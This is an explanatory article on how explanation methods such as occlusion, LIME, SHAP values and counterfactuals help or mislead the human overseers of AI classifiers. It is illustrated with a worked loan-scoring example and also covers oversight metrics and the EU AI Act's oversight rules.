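# Explanations for human overseers of AI classifiers: which input features to show and how to choose rationales for recommended decisions

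## What does an overseer check, and what can an explanation add?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It may sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay, head scans by whether they show a bleed, or online posts by whether they break a rule. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting the program to many past cases with known outcomes. Where a mistake would harm someone, organisations often let the classifier only recommend a decision. A person, called the overseer, can then accept the recommendation, override it or escalate the case to a colleague.

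The overseer usually cannot follow the calculation behind a recommendation, because a modern classifier combines many inputs in complex ways. Designers therefore add explanations. Some show which inputs most influenced the output. Others are rationales, which give reasons for the recommended decision, usually in words. How much either can help depends on what the overseer must check and what they already know.

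### The loan case

A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to recommend whether to approve consumer loans. The classifier takes a dozen features (inputs) from each application, such as monthly income, the share of income that goes to existing debts, payments missed in the past two years, time in the current job, and postcode. From these it computes a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). It recommends approval if the score is below the bank's threshold of 0.20, and refusal otherwise.

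That threshold reflects the bank's costs. A repaid loan earns the bank about 1,000 euros and a default costs it about 4,000. A loan with default probability q earns the bank 1,000(1 − q) − 4,000q euros on average, which falls to zero at q = 0.20.

One applicant takes home 2,400 euros a month, spends 35% of it on existing debts, started the current job eight months ago and missed two payments last spring. The score is 0.31. At that score, the expected result of lending is 690 − 1,240 = −550 euros, so the classifier recommends refusal and the file goes to a loan officer.

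The officer needs to judge whether refusal is the right decision for this applicant, not redo the arithmetic. A correct calculation can still give the wrong answer if an input is false or misleading, or if a relevant fact never reached the classifier. Suppose the file contains a permanent employment contract signed last week and a letter in which the applicant's former bank admits that its own failed transfer caused both missed payments. The officer can read these documents, but the classifier has no feature for either.

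The classifier was trained on tens of thousands of past loans, and its predictions may also reflect a pattern the officer has never noticed, such as a recent job change mattering much more for people with heavy debts. This is complementary information, which means information that could improve a decision and that the overseer's own judgment does not yet reflect.

Here, a recommendation counts as wrong if the bank would decide differently with all the relevant facts. Later events may not show whether a recommendation was wrong. An applicant with a true default risk of 0.31 has a 0.69 probability of repaying, so one repaid loan does not show that lending was the right decision, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers.

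### Three things an explanation may describe

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined what American law and custom require when people must explain their decisions. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they concluded that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. In the loan case, the missed payments were the main factor. Without them, the score would have been 0.17 and the recommendation would have been approval.

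Answers like these describe what moved the classifier's output. Measuring that influence requires a baseline, which is a reference input or population to compare the case with. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output. But a faithful explanation can point to a feature that is poor evidence about the applicant, and the classifier may lack access to good evidence. Whether the decision is justified also depends on the bank's rules and the law, as well as on the facts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give examples of unjustified grounds, such as a surgeon postponing an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a decision about housing that takes race into account. They also mention a lender that wrongly left out a factor by never checking the credit report.

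The three come apart for single items in the loan file:

| Item | Did it move the score? | Is it evidence about repayment? | Could it justify refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | Yes, strongly upward | Hardly, given the former bank's letter | No, the applicant was not at fault |
| Postcode | Yes, slightly upward | Somewhat, if default rates differ between districts | No, if bank policy forbids refusing people for where they live |
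| New permanent contract | No, the classifier never received it | Yes, it makes a steady income more likely | No, it favours approval |

An officer who reads "missed payments raised the score" can easily conclude that the applicant is unreliable, and then that there are grounds to refuse. The display supports only the statement about the score. It is still useful because it leads the officer to the missed payments, and so to the letter showing that they should not count against the applicant. It could never have led the officer to the contract. A fluent rationale may instead cite sound evidence that played no part in the score. That would help the officer decide about the applicant but mislead the officer about the classifier.

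### When the officer improves on the classifier

Whatever an explanation describes, it changes outcomes only by changing what the overseer accepts and overrides. Two rates capture this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define agreement with correct predictions as the share of trials in which a participant chose the AI's answer when that answer was right. They define the error recovery rate as the share in which the participant rejected a wrong answer and chose the correct one. Write *a* for the agreement rate, *r* for the error recovery rate and *p* for the accuracy of the AI alone. If there are only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong one always yields the right one, and

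team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

The first term counts correct recommendations that the overseer accepts, and the second counts wrong ones that the overseer fixes. Subtracting *p* gives the team's gain over the AI alone, (1 − p)·r − p·(1 − a). This gain is positive only if the overseer fixes more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the bank's classifier is right in 80 cases out of 100, and compare two officers:

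| Of 100 cases, with p = 0.8 | Officer A: a = 0.90, r = 0.30 | Officer B: a = 0.95, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 86 |

Officer A corrects 6 errors but still makes fewer correct decisions than the classifier's 80. Officer B makes 6 more correct decisions than the classifier. Both override 14 recommendations, so a manager who tracked only how often officers override would see no difference, even though 10 of B's overrides are right and only 6 of A's are. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. A does this 14 times and B does it 10 times.

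The condition gets harder to meet as classifiers improve. At p = 0.8, an officer must override wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones, since p/(1 − p) = 4. At p = 0.95, the factor is 19, and Officer B, with the same override rates, would lower accuracy from 95% to 92.75%. A recovery rate of one half is also hard to reach. In a study by Cohen and colleagues using logic questions, participants reached 47.5% with the best form of support.

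Real overseers do fail the condition. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, participants got about 64% correct, 11 points below the score from accepting all the advice.

An explanation can also raise *a* and lower *r* by making every recommendation look more convincing. Because most recommendations are right, overall accuracy may still rise even though the overseer catches fewer mistakes. A bank might accept this if it appointed the officer to raise average accuracy, but it should not if it wanted a safeguard against the classifier's errors.

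Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some cost the bank more than others. Suppose Officer A's six repairs all stopped loans that would have defaulted, saving 24,000 euros, and the eight errors all turned away people who would have repaid, costing 8,000 euros. Officer A then saved the bank a net 16,000 euros, even though the number of correct decisions fell from 80 to 78. That figure does not include the harm to the eight applicants. The formula also leaves out escalation, whose value depends on how well the next person decides.

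A high recovery rate could come from evidence that the human has and the AI lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that if the human weighs all the evidence by the rules of probability, the team is at least as accurate as either member alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains the human's. An officer who sees only the classifier's twelve features, and knows nothing else of use, can add little. The letter and the contract make the officer worth consulting because they contain evidence that the classifier doesn't see.

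People depart from that ideal, and the same analysis finds that the AI alone then does best under some conditions and the unaided human under others. One such departure is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. The loan officer notices two missed payments, then sees a high score, and takes these as two separate warnings, even though the score is high because of the missed payments. Displaying feature influence is useful here because it lets the officer see that the score already counts the missed payments.

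A human and an AI working together can do better than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court files from "default" cases, meaning cases that one side did not contest. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than both the AI alone and reviewers without it.

### What an overseer needs besides information

The officer may have read the letter, understood the display and concluded that the refusal is wrong, but still let it stand. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They distinguish between taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, in which the human and AI together outperform either alone.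 Officer A detects errors but does not achieve synergy. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a list by Sterz and colleagues of what an effective overseer needs. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the means to intervene; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it; self-control, which fatigue can undermine; and fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job properly. Explanations mainly help with epistemic access, so a better display will not change much if the bank counts every override against an officer's monthly target.

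Overseers therefore need real authority in their daily work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override, and that doing so should not harm their careers where managers measure throughput. It also recommends training them on cases that are known to be wrong. A bank can also mix such cases into the ordinary workload to measure its officers' recovery rate directly, without waiting years for loans to fail.

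Time is an equally basic limit on what an overseer can check. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. For a loan officer, the borderline cases would be applications with scores close to 0.20, but checking only those would miss a confident score based on a false input.

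*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation. It focuses mainly on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but several of the mechanisms it describes also apply to a single risk score. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and they agree with it more often if they see its answer before forming their own (anchoring). People who rely on automation for long periods also lose the skills they would need to correct it. An officer who has not assessed an application from scratch for two years is poorly prepared to notice that the classifier has misjudged one.

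Approval that has become routine provides no oversight (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). To detect this, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes checking how often overseers reject outputs, why, and how long they take to do so. It also proposes reading individual cases, because a high correction rate is not in itself a good sign, as the example of Officers A and B, with 14 overrides each, shows.

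### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has made some of these conditions a duty. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission counts among them a system that scores a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The loan classifier falls squarely under that description. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

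- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require any particular kind, and it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Any duty to give the applicant reasons comes from elsewhere in the law.

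The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that the deployer, here the bank, must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The rule does not mention time, but a bank that allowed its officers 15 seconds a file could hardly claim to support them. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

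None of this binds the bank yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A classifier that the bank puts into service before December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

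## How is a feature's influence on a classifier's output measured?

A loan officer looking at a score of 0.31 may want to know how much of it comes from the applicant's missed payments. This can seldom be read directly from the classifier's formula, because the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others. Researchers therefore change the classifier's inputs and record what happens to the score.

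*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) is an early paper that aims to measure how much each input influences a system's decisions about a person or a group, using only the ability to feed in inputs and read the outputs. In its example, a moving company's hiring classifier receives each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, which are strongly correlated. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Doing this with lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the women's results more than gender does, which the correlations alone could not have shown.

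### A loan classifier with two features

Suppose the bank's classifier uses only two yes-or-no features, missed payments and low income. The bank has 180 past applications on file.

| Missed payments? | Low income? | Score | Past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 80 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 50 |

A new applicant has missed payments and has a low income, so the score is 0.80 and the recommendation is refusal. Running the classifier without a feature would help show what that feature contributed, but most classifiers cannot run with an input left blank. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the classifier they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

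A common way to simulate removal is to fill the gap with values from other applicants and average the resulting scores. Half of the 180 past applicants have a low income, so if only the missed payments are known, the expected score is ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.50. One third of past applicants missed payments, so if only the low income is known, the expected score is ⅓ × 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.20 = 0.40. If neither feature is known, the expected score is the average over all 180 files, 0.30. Together, the two features raise the score by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80.

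### Occlusion

The simplest way to measure a feature's influence is to remove only that feature and record how far the score falls. Researchers call this occlusion, a name that fits images best, where it means covering one patch at a time. Here, removing the missed payments lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, an influence of 0.40. Removing the low income instead lowers it to 0.50, an influence of 0.30.

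These add up to 0.70, although the score rose by only 0.50. Missed payments alone add 0.20 to the average score, and low income alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present. Removing either feature eliminates this joint effect, so occlusion counts it twice.

The figures are still correct as the scores the classifier would be expected to give if it did not know a feature. But an officer who has a reason to disregard a feature may want a different score. To disregard the missed payments, for example, the officer needs the score with "no missed payments" entered, which is 0.20. The 0.40 from occlusion still allows for a one-in-three chance that the applicant missed payments.

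### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the classifier near one case with a formula simple enough to read. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching random sets of features off.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
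4. Fit a weighted sum of at most K features to the classifier's outputs, by minimising the total of weight × (classifier's score − formula's score)².

The coefficients in the fitted formula are the influences. With two features there are only four possible copies, and their scores are the 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 worked out above. Suppose the weight halves with each feature switched off. The best fit is then

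score ≈ 0.211 + 0.333 × (missed payments) + 0.233 × (low income).

For the applicant, this gives about 0.78 instead of the true 0.80, because a plain sum cannot include the joint effect. The coefficients also depend on the weights. With equal weights, they are 0.30 and 0.20. If switching off each feature divides the weight by ten, they are 0.38 and 0.28, close to the occlusion results.

LIME suits an officer who wants to know which few features matter most for files similar to this one, but the developer decides which files count as similar. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the classifier and showing the user that estimate. Random sampling also makes the explanation uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust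 to sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists it among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

The method can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

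### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953, as part of game theory, to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the explanation method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as the contributors and divides the difference between the case's score and the baseline score among them.

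The idea is to reveal the features one after another, note how much each changes the expected score, and average over all possible orders. The loan case has two orders:

| Order | Missed payments add | Low income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then income | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Income, then missed payments | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

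The values sum to the rise of 0.50. Each feature receives its separate effect plus half of the joint effect.

For *d* features, write v(S) for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, both shares are ½.

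Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v(S) gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its values.

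Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula by requiring a different set of properties. One of these, consistency, means that the value assigned to a feature must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. They showed that LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, and found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly.

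The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the bank's full classifier, with twelve features, has 4,096. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs usually sample some of the orders or sets, although a fast exact method exists for classifiers made of decision trees.

Shapley values suit an officer who wants to know how the score got from the average to its present level. They do not show what the score would be without a feature. Subtracting the Shapley value for missed payments, 0.30, from the score of 0.80 leaves 0.50, but the expected score is 0.40 when missed payments are unknown and 0.20 when "no missed payments" is entered. Researchers have also applied the method to quantities other than the score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues,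 2025) applies it to the value of complementary information.

### Counterfactual explanations

An officer may care more about what would have led to approval than about each feature's share of the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving this kind of explanation to people affected by decisions. For example, a bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. An overseer can use the same explanations.

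To find one, a program searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired score y′ and differs as little as possible from the real case x. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the classifier, d measures the distance between the two cases, and the program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies between people, and then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

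The applicant with the score of 0.31 earns 2,400 euros a month and spends 35% of it on debts. Suppose that an income of 3,000 euros would lower the score to 0.19, and so would a debt share of 23%. If the median absolute deviations are 500 euros and 8 percentage points, the distances are 600/500 = 1.2 for income and 12/8 = 1.5 for debt share, so the program reports the income. Without the scaling, it would compare 600 with 12 and report the debt share. Most applicants have missed no payments, so the median absolute deviation of the number of missed payments is zero, and the developer has to choose another scale for that feature.

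The closest counterfactual may not be the most useful one. Removing this applicant's missed payments would also lead to approval, and the officer needs to know this because of the former bank's letter. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an unscaled distance, the program changed race to impossible values such as 0.3, where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. After they scaled the distance and restricted race to its two real values, the explanations for white students changed only the exam result, while those for black students also changed race. This showed that the predictions for black students depended on race. The predictions for white students may also have depended on it, since a counterfactual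 describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

### Features that act only together

The measures differ most when the effect of one feature depends entirely on another. Two other hypothetical versions of the loan classifier illustrate this. In the "both needed" version, the score is 0.80 if an applicant has both missed payments and a low income, and 0.05 otherwise. In the "either enough" version, either feature alone is enough for a score of 0.80. The applicant again has both features, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. LIME halves the weight of a perturbed sample for each feature switched off.

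| Measure | Both needed | Either enough | What an overseer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.75 each | 0 each | How much does the score fall without this feature? |
| LIME | 0.50 each | 0.25 each | Which features matter most for files like this one? |
| Shapley values | 0.375 each | 0.375 each | How did the score get from the baseline to here? |
| Counterfactual | Change either one | Change both | What would have led to approval? |

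In the "either enough" version, an officer relying on occlusion would see two zeros and might think that neither feature mattered. Shapley values avoid this, but they are the same for both versions, so the officer cannot use them to judge whether resolving one problem would help. The counterfactual shows whether it would, but not how far each feature moved the score.

Some measures show the joint effects of features. Datta and colleagues measure the average contribution of each input and also the influence of a whole set of inputs, by replacing the whole set at once. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of Shapley values that assigns separate amounts to pairs or larger groups of features.

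### Choosing the baseline

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the need for a baseline to research suggesting that when people explain things to one another, they answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" The baseline serves as Q. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing the comparison group to fit the question.

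The calculation so far compares the applicant who scored 0.80 with all 180 past applicants, so it explains why the score is higher than average. An officer who wonders why this person was not approved should compare them with approved applicants. In the original two-feature classifier, these are the 80 people with neither problem, who all score 0.05 (people with one problem score 0.20, which is not below the bank's threshold). Compared with this group, missed payments or low income alone raises the score to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.80. Each feature's Shapley value is then (0.15 + 0.60)/2 = 0.375.

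Missed payments therefore count 1.5 times as much as low income in one comparison and equally in the other, although the classifier and the applicant are the same in both. Low income is more common than missed payments among all applicants, so the average of 0.30 already includes more of its effect. If the officer instead compares the applicant with one earlier applicant who also missed payments but had a higher income and scored 0.20, low income accounts for the entire difference of 0.60. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁ × x₂ and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

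There may be no neutral baseline for measuring a feature's influence. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show the problem with using zero for every feature. In their example, being male has an influence of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. Using averages is also a problem, because the average of a yes-or-no feature describes nobody. A display that reads "missed payments: +0.30" is incomplete unless it also gives the comparison group.

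### Breaking or keeping correlations

Filling in a missing feature also requires choosing whose values to use. Of the 60 past applicants who missed payments, 50 also had a low income. The calculation above drew incomes from all 180 files, which removes the correlation between missed payments and low income and gives what researchers call marginal Shapley values. Drawing incomes only from the 60 who missed payments keeps the correlation and gives conditional Shapley values.

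Keeping the correlation between missed payments and low income raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.70 when only missed payments are known, and from 0.40 to 0.53 when only low income is known. The Shapley value for missed payments rises from 0.30 to 0.33, because missed payments now also indicate that income is probably low, and the value for low income falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

Conditional values can even attribute influence to a feature that the classifier ignores. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose classifier recommends every man and no woman. Of the applicants, 10% are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 50% are men who do. For a man who lifts well, the marginal values are 0.10 for gender and 0 for lifting. The conditional values are 0.05 each, so a sexist rule appears to be based equally on gender and lifting ability. Chen and colleagues describe a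 real example, in which a mortality model did not use body mass index, but the index still received high importance because it was correlated with features such as arm circumference.

Breaking correlations also has a drawback, because it creates combinations of feature values that rarely occur, and the classifier's output for them may mean little. Covert and colleagues argue that keeping correlations is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability. But keeping them requires the developer to estimate how every set of features depends on every other, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, and few past cases will match on many features at once. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

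*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal values for explaining the model itself and conditional values for explaining the wider system in which it operates. Marginal values break the correlations between features, so they show a loan officer more directly whether the classifier used the postcode. Conditional values keep those correlations, which can help an auditor who suspects that permitted features are acting as proxies for a forbidden one. A screen labelled "SHAP" could show either kind, because Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally but often approximated them by treating features as independent.

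### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another showed it as a factor against refusal.

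The researchers then applied six methods to classifiers for tables, text and images: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of features that appear in both of two methods' lists of top features. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists.

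In records of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features to list, but two random lists of five out of seven would share 3.6 features on average. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which have twenty features. Disagreement was severe on news texts, where most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

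For images, agreement between methods was mixed. LIME and SHAP had 95% feature agreement when both used the same large patches, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically zero.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the defendants' records, two methods that report the gradient itself agreed strongly with each other, as did two that also account for the size of the input or its distance from a baseline, but agreement between the two groups was poor. A feature with a steep gradient can still contribute little to the difference from the baseline if its value is close to the baseline's. *GRANITE* (2026) points to two other sources of disagreement, how methods treat joint effects and how they treat correlations, and divides cases into regions where these matter less. Explanations from a single method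 can also differ with its settings, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) discusses for flood detection from radar images.

When Krishna and colleagues showed people who worked with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers the respondents either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training classifiers so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be unsuited to the overseer's question. It is safer for the bank to decide what its officers need to ask, and then choose the method and baseline that answer it.

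Even a fixed method can assign features different influence in classifiers that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared such classifiers on 24 datasets and found that the influential features were largely the same for classifiers of the same type, such as two tree-based ones, but often differed between types. If the bank replaced a tree-based classifier with a linear one, its officers could see the same recommendations with different features listed beside them. Both lists could be faithful, because the two classifiers may reach the same result in different ways.

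## When does an influence score mislead an overseer?

An influence score can accurately describe the classifier and still be poor evidence about the applicant, as the missed payments in the loan case showed. It can also leave the overseer with a false belief about the classifier. Better software may fix the second problem, but it cannot turn an accurate description of the classifier into evidence about a person.

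### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose repayment depends on an applicant's usual bank balance, *a*, but the bank sees only the balance on the day of the application, x₁. That balance may be higher than usual because the salary has just arrived, or lower because the rent has just gone out, so x₁ = a + n, where *n* is the difference from the usual balance. The bank works out *n* from the dates of the salary and the rent, and gives it to the model as a second feature, x₂ = n.

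People with high and low balances apply on all days of the month, so *n* is unrelated to *a*, and someone who knew only x₂ could do no better than guess. Yet the best model is x₁ − x₂, because (a + n) − n = a. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature.

Take an applicant whose usual balance is 400 euros, but whose account holds 1,000 euros today because of a payday effect of 600. Among all applicants, the usual balance averages 500 and the payday effect averages zero. The model's output is 1,000 − 600 = 400, which is 100 below average. The explanation methods divide that shortfall as follows:

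| Measure | Balance today (x₁) | Payday effect (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME and marginal Shapley values | +500 | −600 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0 | −100 |
| Closest counterfactual with an output of 500 | Raise by 50 | Lower by 50 |

The conditional values are for the case where both quantities follow a bell curve and *n* varies twice as much as *a*. The counterfactual uses straight-line distance.

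In every row, the payday effect looks at least as important as the balance. An officer could easily read −600 as a serious mark against the applicant. The counterfactual is no more useful as advice, because applying on a different day would not change the applicant's usual balance.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a classification problem with two features and adjustable noise. It shows mathematically that LIME, both forms of SHAP and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor some influence whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Showing only the top features would not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature that carries the information. The earlier *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*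 (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data containing suppressors.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors are widespread in real data. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. But normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret a reading. A doctor who sees a large influence for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one age group than another. Or the doctor, knowing that age is unrelated to the disease, could reject a good model.

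The usual tests of faithfulness do not detect this. A common one removes a feature and checks whether the predictions get worse. Without x₂, the model would estimate this applicant's usual balance at 1,000 euros instead of 400, so the test confirms that x₂ matters.

Some methods do give x₂ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies together with the model's output across the data. The output here equals *a*, which is unrelated to *n*, so the payday effect gets a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the data's correlations as well as the model. But their proof covers a simple linear problem, and they do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. It is unclear what score a slightly related feature should get.

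### In defence of the score

The criticism depends on what counts as important. Haufe and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome on its own. By that standard x₂ is unimportant, but an officer who already knows today's balance learns a lot from it. Under the assumptions behind the conditional values, a balance of 1,000 euros suggests a usual balance of 600, and learning the payday effect lowers that estimate to the correct 400. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and call their definition tentative. The officer's specific mistake is therefore to count the payday effect against the applicant when it only corrects the reading of the balance.

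An overseer may also want to know how the model behaves, regardless of what its features mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that influence scores can be true to the model or to the data, and that the choice should depend on the application. Suppose the bank's software misread the salary date and the payday effect was really zero, so the output should have been 1,000 instead of 400. The influence of −600 correctly flags x₂ as worth checking, whereas Pattern's value of zero would hide it.

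Researchers disagree about which Shapley values to use by default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. Both types give a nonzero value for the payday effect.

### Why a strange explanation does not show a wrong decision

An overseer can know how the model behaves without knowing whether its decision about this applicant was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors cannot show whether a decision was correct, even to someone whose intuitions about lending are all correct. They write about people contesting decisions made about themselves, but the argument applies equally to a loan officer.

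Their proof uses a model with one feature, x, which here can stand for an applicant's true probability of repaying. The bank should lend if x is above 0.5. The faulty model doubles x whenever x is below 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.20 therefore gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while x = 0.26 would have led to an estimate of 0.52 and approval. An officer who sees this counterfactual may object that two such similar people should get the same decision. The objection is sound and shows that the model makes a mistake, but the mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26, since the model was right to refuse the actual applicant.

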